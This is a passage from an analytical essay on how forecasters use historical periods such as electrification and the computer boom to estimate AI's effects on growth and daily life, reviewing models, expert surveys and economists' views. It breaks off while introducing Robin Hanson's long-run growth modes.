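An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year raises output by 13.8 percent over ten years, while an extra 0.8 points raises it by 8.3 percent. American output is roughly $90,000 a person, so the choice between the two waves changes the ten-year forecast by about $5,000 a person per year. That much extra income would be welcome but would hardly change what a home looks like.

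Aghion and Bunel expect the gain to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. They think AI could also raise growth permanently by helping people produce ideas, but they don't estimate by how much. How long the gain lasts matters more than the choice of wave. A forecaster who added 1.3 points to annual growth for 50 years would predict 91 percent more output, while one who stopped after ten years would predict 13.8 percent more.

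The last column of the table shows that growth after each wave fell below its rate before the wave. From 1996 to 2017, which includes the digital wave and the years after it, American growth averaged about 1.65 percent a year, only a quarter of a percentage point above the rate before the wave. A forecast can therefore be much higher if its reference period ends before growth falls. The Depression and the 2008 financial crisis probably explain part of these falls, so they don't show that a technological wave must end in a slump.

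The two waves were also measured in different places, electricity in Western Europe and digital technology in the United States. Productivity growth in Western Europe slowed after the mid-1990s while America's rose, so a digital wave measured in Europe would have shown no increase. The European electricity figure may also be too high because Europe was still recovering from the First World War in the early 1920s, although Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the war's effects.

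Even for one wave of technology in one country, the estimate depends on what the forecaster counts. OECD economists cite estimates that digital technology contributed 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Aghion and Bunel's figure is lower, at 0.8 points, because it comes from comparing growth before and during the boom, which leaves out what digital technology was already contributing beforehand.

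### Borrowing a speed of adoption

The OECD economists take a different lesson from history. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, estimate how much AI helps with a single task today and use earlier technologies only to judge how many firms will adopt it. For each industry, they multiply three numbers:

productivity gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × share of firms using AI

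One forecast uses a productivity gain of 30 percent per task, based on studies of workers such as programmers and customer service agents. It puts the share of firms that use AI after ten years at 23 percent if AI spreads as electricity did, and at 40 percent if it spreads as computers and the internet did. In an industry where AI can help with half of the tasks, the ten-year gain is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23, or about 3.5 percent, with electricity as the reference. With computers and the internet as the reference, it is 6 percent.

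They then add up the gains across industries, including the benefit to firms that buy cheaper legal or software services. For the United States, AI adds between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or 4 to 9 percent more output after ten years. The choice of period explains only part of that range, because the faster scenario also assumes that new software lets AI help with more tasks. If only adoption changed, from 23 to 40 percent, the 0.4 points would rise to about 0.7.

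Electricity is the pessimistic choice in Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 slides, also titled *Miracle or Myth*, because they count from the development of the electric motor, and firms took a long time to rebuild their factories around motors. For Aghion and Bunel, electricity is the optimistic choice because productivity grew so fast once firms had rebuilt. Both descriptions of electricity are accurate, so a forecaster who says "AI is like electricity" has to say whether AI will be as slow, as powerful or both.

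*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to the G7 countries and added a third, faster speed. Each range in the table runs from the smallest gain among those countries to the largest.

| Speed of adoption | Reference technology | Added growth a year | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
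| Slow | Electricity | 0.2 to 0.4 points | 2 to 4% |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 0.5 to 1.0 points | 5 to 10% |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 0.8 to 1.3 points | 8 to 14% |

The medium and fast rows again assume both more capable AI and faster adoption. These additions are large relative to recent growth in the G7, where output per hour grew only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD report summarised in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026).

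The United States and Britain gain most at every speed, because finance, software and professional services make up nearly a quarter of their economies. Japan and Italy gain least. In *AI meets trade* (2026), which adds international trade, the gain in income per person ranges from 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year across OECD and G20 countries in a single central scenario. So the choice of country can matter as much as the choice of period. Countries that adopt AI slowly still gain something by importing cheaper goods and services from faster adopters.

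AI adoption is already faster than in the slow scenario, since the share of firms using AI reached 17 percent in little more than three years, according to the Census Bureau. But the formula assumes that a firm that adopts AI uses it for every task it could help with, which makes the forecast too high because few firms do that yet. The other two inputs probably make it too low, because the 30 percent gain comes from early studies and the list of tasks AI can help with starts from what language models could do in 2023. A forecaster who updates the speed of adoption but not these two inputs is forecasting the spread of older AI that firms have already replaced.

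### Information technology or an industrial revolution

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* makes the two comparisons in the same climate-economy model, DICE-AI. Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang built it by adding an AI industry to DICE, a well-known model in which economic growth causes emissions and the resulting warming damages the economy.

Without AI, growth in world income per person slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. If AI resembles information technology, growth settles at about 2.1 percent in the second half of the century. In that case, income is 4 percent higher than without AI by mid-century and 14 percent higher by 2100. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. Incomes double every 33 years at 2.1 percent and every 17 years at 4.1 percent.

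The three economists also calculate that, leaving aside its effects on the climate, having AI is worth as much as consuming 7 percent more every year from now on in the first case, and 86 percent more in the second. If governments do little to cut emissions, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the first case and 0.8°C in the second. Ye, Tol and Wang conclude that the path AI takes is a deeper source of uncertainty about warming than the unknowns about AI's own emissions.

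The 4.1 percent comes from three episodes. The first industrial revolution raised productivity growth in England from about 2 to 5 percent a decade, a factor of 2.5. The second, from 1870 to 1914, raised growth in world income per person from 0.54 to 1.20 percent a year. The third, the digital revolution after 1970, raised it from 1.20 to 2.50 percent. On average, growth increased by a factor of about 2.3, and 2.3 times 1.8 percent is 4.1 percent.

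Choosing to multiply growth rates rather than add percentage points has a large effect on the forecast. The three revolutions added roughly 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth, or about 0.75 on average. Adding that average to 1.8 percent gives less than 2.6 percent, which is much closer to the information-technology case than to 4.1 percent. Aghion and Bunel add points, and their answer would also change if they multiplied. They put France's underlying productivity growth at 0.5 percent a year. Adding the electricity wave raises it to 1.8 percent, but multiplying it by the same proportion as in the 1920s raises it only to about 0.9 percent. No economic law determines whether a technology adds to growth or multiplies it, so a forecaster should try both.

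DICE-AI also uses the digital era on both sides of the comparison, with information technology as the example of a modest effect on growth and the digital revolution after 1970 as one of the three industrial revolutions in the dramatic case. The contradiction is partly geographic, because American growth slowed a little after 1970 while many Asian countries were catching up fast. If a forecaster credits the Asian growth to computers, the period after 1970 looks like a revolution.

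The information-technology label on the modest case can also mislead. Ye, Tol and Wang deliberately chose a cautious value from published estimates of AI's effect, rather than measuring what computers did to growth in the 1990s. That is why their case adds only 4 percent to income by mid-century, while Aghion and Bunel's digital wave adds 8.3 percent to output in ten years.

### Infinite software and a 2 percent raise

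These calculations use history as a source for a growth rate or an adoption rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead use it to estimate how automation works. Their model depends on weak links, the tasks that hold the others back. For example, a phone company has to design, manufacture, market and sell its phones, and a brilliant design is worth little if nobody can build it.

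They write total output as a combination of the outputs of all the tasks:

output = (sum over tasks of (task output)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task.

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because the times needed for the tasks then add up. Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work for each product, 2 of them for software. If AI makes the software instantly and perfectly, each product still takes 98 hours, so the company can make about 2 percent more products (100/98 times as many). Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinite software would make Americans about 2 percent richer.

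For any other value of σ, the gain depends on the share s of the economy that the perfected tasks make up:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of the economy | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work that people do by thinking | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

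Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent for thinking work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19. They prefer 0.3 mainly because studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines find low values. They also point to computers. A chip now has tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s and computing has become almost free, but the share of income that businesses pay for it rose only to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Filippucci, Gal and Schief report a similar pattern in the American industry that makes computers and electronics. Between 1995 and 2007, its total factor productivity rose by around 800 percent, while its share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

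Most of this evidence about computers comes from the late period, so even a general argument about weak links depends partly on which years are chosen. The evidence is still good, because few products have ever become cheaper so quickly.

The infinite-software example is not a forecast, because it counts only what software does today, and very cheap software would spread to tasks that people now do in other ways. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. The important question is therefore how quickly machines take over new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti use the past to answer it.

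### What calibrating on the years since 1950 assumes

Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model by choosing its numbers so that it reproduced past data. To do this, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over, which no statistical agency records. They asked a research tool from OpenAI to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. The estimated share for all private business rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

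Jones and Tonetti combined an AI tool's estimates of the rate of automation, a measurement they call "heroic", with official productivity data. They concluded that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, that minimum lead shrinks to 0.1 points.

In the forecast, machines keep this lead, people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year (a figure chosen by judgement), and new ideas get harder to find. Automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. The March 2026 version is marked as preliminary.

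The calibration treats 1950 to 2023 as one steady process, although those years include the postwar boom, the slowdown after 1973, the computer boom and the weak 2010s. As an alternative, Jones and Tonetti use a different industry rather than different years, asking what would happen if the whole economy behaved like the makers of computers and electronics between 1987 and 2017.

| | Private business, 1950–2023 | Computer industry, 1987–2017 |
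|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth, 2040 | About 3% higher | About 2.4 times as high |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth, 2060 | 13% higher | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

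The forecast of the fastest change in the table therefore comes from the supposedly quiet late period. Computer manufacturing changed faster in those years than almost anything in the early period, but it was a small part of the economy. A forecaster who calls AI "like the computer" could mean the computer's modest effect on the whole country or the rapid change in computer manufacturing.

The two columns differ so much because automation feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback roughly as follows:

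feedback ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current growth in total output

With σ at 0.3 and total output growing 3 percent a year, the ratio for private business is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1. For the computer industry, where the automation rate is about 4 percent, it is about 2. Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1, although that rate can be very high and take a very long time to reach.

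The model's feedback passes 1 at an automation rate of about 1.75 percent a year, almost exactly the historical average. Jones and Tonetti find that the rate has slowed slightly since 2000, so a forecaster using only the years before then would probably get a feedback above 1, and one using only the years since would get a feedback below 1. The difference is small for people alive today, because the effects of a feedback just over 1 would take many decades to show. But the model's very long-run forecast depends on a small difference in an uncertain automation rate.

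An obvious weakness of the computer calibration is that it starts with income growing 4.2 percent a year in the early 2020s, about twice the actual rate. Its projections are also unstable. In the March paper, growth reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income by mid-century is about 7 times the old trend. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the same scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, and income by mid-century is about 23 times the old trend.

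The investment firm Vanguard fits its forecasting model to data going back to 1890. This is further back than Jones and Tonetti go, and it covers all of the early and late periods.

#### Coey's objection

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of the model. Coey calls the model a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to change growth dramatically. He argues that calibrating on more than 40 years of data predicts what will happen if the trends of those years continue, but leaves out the important developments of the last three to five years.

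Coey lists several features that the model lacks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, but in practice companies have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It has no digital workers, whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in them. In the model, people and machines also never work together on a task, although many people use AI that way. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

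Jones and Tonetti's version of 29 March, published 18 days after Coey's essay, keeps the single stock of ideas that he criticised. Their computer calibration partly answers his complaint about recent news, since it lets AI break with the past. A fair reply to his point about research is that companies had the same reasons to aim research at their bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Digital workers may matter less than they seem, because a machine in the model can already replace a person completely at any task it does more cheaply.

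The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will take over the tasks people still do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones expects, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Calibrating on past decades cannot settle whether the past rate of automation still applies.

Jones doesn't treat the slower calibration as his own prediction about life in general. In his May slides, he says he expects AI to change the world "much more" between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also points out that people have worked on self-driving cars for more than 20 years since a well-known 2005 driverless-vehicle race.

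### The same exercise with homes and health

All of these forecasts measure output or income. We can do a similar calculation for the household and health figures by assuming the next 25 years repeat the average pace of either the early or the late period.

| Change over 25 years | At the early pace | At the late pace | Early change ÷ late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | +64% | +56% | 1.1 |
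| Output per hour | +81% | +49% | 1.7 |
| New kinds of goods reaching most homes | About 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Life expectancy at birth | +9.3 years | +4.1 years | 2.3 |
| Homes gaining piped water | 29 in 100 | At most 3 in 100 | About 10 |
| Workers leaving farming | 13 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 13 |
| Further years expected at 65 | +1.0 | +2.3 | 0.4 |
| Women's weekly housework | −2 hours | −7.5 hours | 0.3 |

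(The housework figures use 1900 to 1965 and 1965 to 2005, and the late health figures stop at 2019.)

The choice of period hardly affects the income forecast, but it matters much more for life expectancy and running water. After 25 years, a country that grew at the early pace would be only about 5 percent richer than one that grew at the late pace, and few families could tell the difference. They could tell whether children born that year would live four years longer than the last generation or nine, and whether 3 homes in 100 had just got running water or 29.

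In the last two rows, pensioners' health and women's housework changed more in the late period than in the early one, so someone forecasting either would predict more change by using the late period.

The forecasts in the middle of the table can't come true as written, because nearly every American home already has piped water and under 2 percent of workers are on farms. To use these rows, a forecaster has to translate them into changes that could still happen, which is fairly easy for workers. Office and administrative support jobs make up roughly 12 percent of American employment, so the early pace would be like nearly all of those jobs disappearing by the early 2050s. At the late pace, about 1 worker in 100 would move to other work.

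Gains in piped water are harder to translate into a forecast about AI. A forecaster might imagine that 29 homes in 100 will gain a robot that does the chores, but would then have to decide whether such a robot is worth as much to a family as its first tap. Growth rates don't have this problem, since 2 percent growth means much the same in 1930 and 2030. But they differ little between the two reference periods, and forecasters need this kind of judgement to apply the household figures that differ more to AI.

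## Which periods do experts rely on when they forecast AI's effects?

Most economists who forecast AI's effects start from the growth of recent decades. They often mention electricity, but usually as evidence that new technologies take a long time to raise output, and less often as a guide to how much life will eventually change.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on the subject. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the survey collected forecasts and written reasons from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average to complete. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and the economists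 who did were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences changed the results little.

Participants read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
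- **Moderate progress:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, so participants had to judge for themselves how quickly people would use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance of being the best match in 2030, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

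The median economist nevertheless expected total output to grow 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the 2.4 percent of 2021 to 2025. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 4.0 percent for superforecasters, 4.5 percent for the public and 5.3 percent for AI experts.

The table shows economists' median forecasts for about 2050. Some of the historical comparisons come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey.

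| | All things considered | With rapid AI progress | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output | 2.5% a year | 3.5% | 4.06% in 1951–1973 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.5% a year | 4.0% | About 2.4% in the early period, 1.6% in the late one |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.5% a year | 2.5% | About 2% after the Second World War |
| Adults working or seeking work | 58.3% | 55% | 62.6% in 2025; last below 60% in the 1960s |
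| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 75% | 80% | 80% in 1939 |
| Median household income | $93,175 | $100,000 | $80,610 in 2023 |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 in 2024 |

Karger and colleagues describe the changes under rapid progress as large but not unprecedented, because growth would approach that of the postwar boom. This is true of total output, but the population grew quickly during the boom and will probably grow slowly in the 2040s. If it grows 0.2 percent a year, total growth of 3.5 percent would mean growth of 3.3 percent per person, well above the 2.5 percent that Jones gives for 1950 to 1973. Even the ordinary forecast would mean 2.3 percent per person, more than in either the early or the late period.

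Similarly, the economists' ordinary forecast for growth in output per hour in the late 2040s matches the early period's pace, although they describe their forecasts as close to recent trends. A forecaster who reads "2.5 percent growth" as a prediction that the late period will continue therefore misses how much faster productivity would have to rise to make up for a workforce that hardly grows.

The forecast for median household income implies much slower growth for families, about 0.5 percent a year from 2023, or 0.8 percent with rapid progress. Gordon's estimate for the bottom 90 percent of adults from 1970 to 2014 was also 0.8 percent. Forecasts of such small gains alongside growth of more than 2 percent per person imply either that most of the extra income goes to people at the top or that participants didn't check their answers for consistency.

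### The history in their written reasons

Economists explaining why capable AI would raise growth only modestly most often said that it would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers. One economist, who expected 3.5 percent growth by 2030, wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but that AI should spread faster. Another, who expected 3 percent, also thought AI would spread faster than electricity, because its users need less new equipment.

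Some economists instead based their estimates of AI's gains on the gains from computers. One thought that even slow AI progress would match the productivity boom of the late 1990s, and that growth would then return to its historical average. Another expected growth of only 1.5 percent by 2030. This economist compared rapid AI progress with the years when firms bought personal computers and then moved business online, and expected the boost from AI to fade as the earlier one did.

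Electricity raised productivity later than computers did, but by more. A forecaster who combines electricity's delay with the computer's smaller gain therefore gets nearly the lowest forecast that the two technologies allow. Anyone who expects AI to be as slow as electricity should at least consider a surge as large as electricity's. That surge might come after the survey's last date, since on electricity's timetable it would arrive in 2059.

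Superforecasters relied on past growth rates more than any other group did. One began with projections from the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the OECD. Another treated the postwar boom as a minimum. This forecaster put growth from 1949 to 1969 at 5.3 percent a year, used that rate as the slow-progress forecast for 2050, and roughly doubled it for rapid progress. The rate is too high by Karger and colleagues' figures, but forecasters can use the same boom as either a minimum or a maximum.

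A few participants did not base their forecasts on precedent. One economist entered 20 percent growth as the best case for 2050 and also saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh ageing, politics and everything else that slows growth.

The survey's design may also have led participants to give more weight to the recent past. The team displayed historical data prominently beside the questions and acknowledges that participants may have relied on it too much. The charts in the paper begin around 1980 for output and 2000 for total factor productivity. If participants saw the same years, all the historical data they were shown came from after 1970.

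### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues also measured where the variation in forecasts comes from. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance into four parts. These are the results for economists' forecasts of growth by 2030.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
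| Disagreement between people about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between people about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of capable AI therefore accounts for about 50 times as much variation as disagreement about whether it will arrive.

Economists disagree about how quickly AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add little growth. The lower and upper quartiles for the chance of rapid progress are 6.7 and 20 percent. The median forecasts of growth by 2030 are 2.0 percent with slow progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, so moving from the lower quartile to the upper raises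 expected growth by less than 0.2 points. When economists assume rapid progress, the quartiles of their growth forecasts are 2.9 and 4.5 percent, a gap of 1.6 points.

The result would differ among people who expect more from AI. The paper's appendix gives an invented example of two forecasters who expect growth of 8 and 6 percent with rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise. The difference between rapid and slower progress then accounts for 89 percent of the variation in their forecasts.

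Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, had reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote his view that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The published models partly support him. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts of the growth AI will add, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The lowest assumes that AI will affect under 5 percent of tasks within ten years, while the highest comes from a model that reaches full automation within decades.

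Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, responds to the survey directly. He imagines AI that can do every task any person can, including physical tasks through robots. He starts with 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, and assumes that their number doubles every year. He then puts them into a standard model:

output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

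Once AI workers far outnumber people, total labour roughly doubles every year. Output then rises by about 59 percent a year even if capital stays fixed, since 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. Cunningham's figure of a third is too low for his own assumptions. If capital grows as well, output roughly doubles every year until land, energy or minerals run short.

He argues that slow adoption would not prevent this. If the economy closed only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and possible output each year, closing half of it would take 20 years. But after five doublings, possible output would be 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5 percent of the gap would be enough to double actual output. Regulation could hold output back, but he thinks the incentive to evade it would become enormous.

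The survey's economists, in contrast, forecast that growth in the late 2040s would be only 1.5 points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Some people have told Cunningham that these forecasts are moderate because they average the possibilities of great success and disaster. He replies that the forecasters would then have given much wider ranges, with lower pessimistic forecasts. In fact, the economists' pessimistic forecast for the late 2040s, which they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, was 1.0 percent with rapid progress and 0.4 percent overall.

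The dispute is partly about whether AI can do most tasks or every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, making a third of the economy's tasks infinitely productive raises output by only about 19 percent, because the remaining tasks limit it. Cunningham accepts the logic but says that if any tasks still limit output this way, AI can't yet do everything. An economist can therefore reasonably forecast 3.5 percent growth for AI that does most things. That forecast is harder to defend for the late 2040s, when robots that could work in any home in 2030 would have had nearly 20 more years to improve.

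Karger and colleagues concede that two people who assumed rapid progress may have imagined different AI systems, so some of the disagreement counted as economic could be about AI instead. They think the effect is small because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

### The expert panel and the Technological Richter Scale

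The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly collected forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public since June 2025. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the Karger questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the original survey, but still expected 2.5 percent growth by 2030. The median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.0 percent.

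The panel also compares AI directly with earlier technologies using the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. These are the upper levels.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
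| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent.

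The average forecast is about Level 8, but the probabilities are spread widely. In 2026 experts gave Level 8 a 35 percent chance, Level 9 a 24 percent chance and Level 10 an 11 percent chance, which leaves about 30 percent for Level 7 or below. Averaging is also questionable if the scale works like an earthquake scale, where each whole step means ten times as much shaking. The distance from credit cards to electricity may not equal the distance from electricity to agriculture.

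### What "like electricity by 2040" says about daily life

Readers can learn little about daily life from a comparison with electricity unless the forecaster names a year. If 2022 corresponds to 1882, 2040 corresponds to 1900. A panellist who means electricity as it was in 1900 is predicting almost no change at home by 2040, while one who means electricity as it was in 1960 is predicting 78 years of change in 18. Silver's phrase "technology of the century" suggests the second meaning, but panellists may not all have read it that way.

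A technology's effect on society can also differ from its effect on homes. The printing press ranks above electricity on the scale, though electricity surely changed ordinary households more. Level 8 also doesn't imply unusual economic growth. American income per person grew about 2 percent a year while electricity spread, so an expert can expect AI to match electricity and still forecast 2.5 percent growth.

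In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030. The median expert also expected self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of ride-hailing trips by then, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024, and 30 percent of adults to turn to AI at least once a day for company or emotional support by 2040, up from 6 percent. In 2026, 68 percent of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and 73 percent thought it would make them better at solving problems.

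Most of these changes concern work, companionship and attention, so they resemble the changes Noah Smith describes since 1990 more than the arrival of taps and refrigerators. The experts describe AI's effects in terms that suggest the early period, but many of their numerical forecasts are closer to an intense version of the late one.

### When AI beat the forecast

In one of the panel's first results, the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance by 2030. The experts had actually forecast what percentage of panellists would choose rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030, and the institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference. A forecast of a vote share is not a probability of winning. Someone who expects a candidate to get 45 percent of the vote may give that candidate almost no chance of winning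 the election. The 23 percent therefore isn't comparable to the 14 percent in the Karger survey, which did ask for probabilities.

A question about mathematics tested the panel's judgement more clearly. In 2025 its experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

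On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) certified the proof on behalf of the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

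If the experts had thought success equally likely in every year, a 60 percent chance by 2040 would mean about 6 percent a year, and less than 10 percent by November 2026. They probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, which makes the early date more surprising. One question can't show that the panel is always too cautious, but progress in programming also came quickly. In spring 2026 the institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

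These results are good evidence that experts underestimated what AI could do, but much weaker evidence about their forecasts of its effects. Even if the median economist in the Karger survey became certain of rapid progress, their growth forecast for the late 2020s would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent a year. Mathematics is also only one part of the description of rapid progress. Figure's household robots, which completed 56 percent of trials in unfamiliar homes, are still far from being able to help in any home in the world.

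### Cowen's half a percentage point

Before the Riemann proof, Tyler Cowen made a similar point about the prize problems. In an interview for Sana's podcast, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he expected AI to solve many of them but doubted that the solutions would raise living standards much until people turned them into products, which requires experiments, regulators' approval and public trust.

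Cowen recommended the Karger survey's results to his blog's readers in *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). His own estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth a year is close to the economists'. The median economist's ordinary forecast is half a point above that economist's forecast for slow AI progress.

Part of Cowen's reasoning is that government, universities, non-profits and much of health care resist change. New organisations may have to replace the existing ones, which can take a generation. Employers will also find it hard to tell a 40-year-old that their whole job has changed and they must start relearning it tomorrow. He would raise his estimate if these institutions rushed to adopt AI, but he thinks that is highly unlikely.

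He takes his number from the late period, 1995 to 1998, when he says better software and inventory management raised productivity growth by about half a point. AI is much better than the software of the 1990s, but he thinks human adoption limits the gain, so it should be about the same size. The 1990s increase may have been larger than he remembers. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, growth in output per hour rose by at least one point after 1995, so his own argument would support an estimate about twice as high.

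Cowen uses a different period to forecast how life will feel. He suggests that electricity may be the best analogy, though he expects AI to take less than the 40 years electricity took, and he compares the coming decades with 1895 to 1925. Each year would seem fairly normal and growth would be a little higher, but after 30 years the whole world would seem different. Hardly any American homes had electric light in 1895, but about half did by the mid-1920s.

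The two periods are compatible because growth statistics poorly capture things that nobody could buy before. A cure for pancreatic cancer, for example, would lower the price of being cured from infinity to a finite sum, which a statistician can't turn into a sensible growth rate. Cowen also says that American growth in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was often below 1 percent, as best anyone can tell. That is probably too low as an average, since Gordon estimates that output per hour grew 1.5 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, but even that is slower than in the late period.

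Some gains never appear in the statistics. An employee who used to spend four hours on a memo and now spends ten minutes may take the rest as free time, and Cowen thinks such hidden leisure is already large. He is most hopeful about medicine, where he expects AI to help cure, over about 40 years, nearly everything that kills people. He also counts health care among the slowest sectors to change and thinks it could grow to 30 or 40 percent of GDP. If he is right, the change that matters most to families would come from the sector where measured growth is likely to be slowest.

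## Why do some forecasters reject both periods?

Some forecasters think neither the early period nor the late one is a good guide to AI. A few look back thousands of years, to times when the growth rate of the whole economy changed. Some expect AI to be unlike earlier technologies because it can both invent things and do the work. Others count the tasks that AI can do, to try to avoid choosing a period.

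### A much longer history

Robin Hanson expects AI to spread slowly, as steam and electricity did, but he has also argued that the world economy may one day speed up abruptly. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of world output into growth modes, in each of which output doubled at a steady pace until a faster mode took over.

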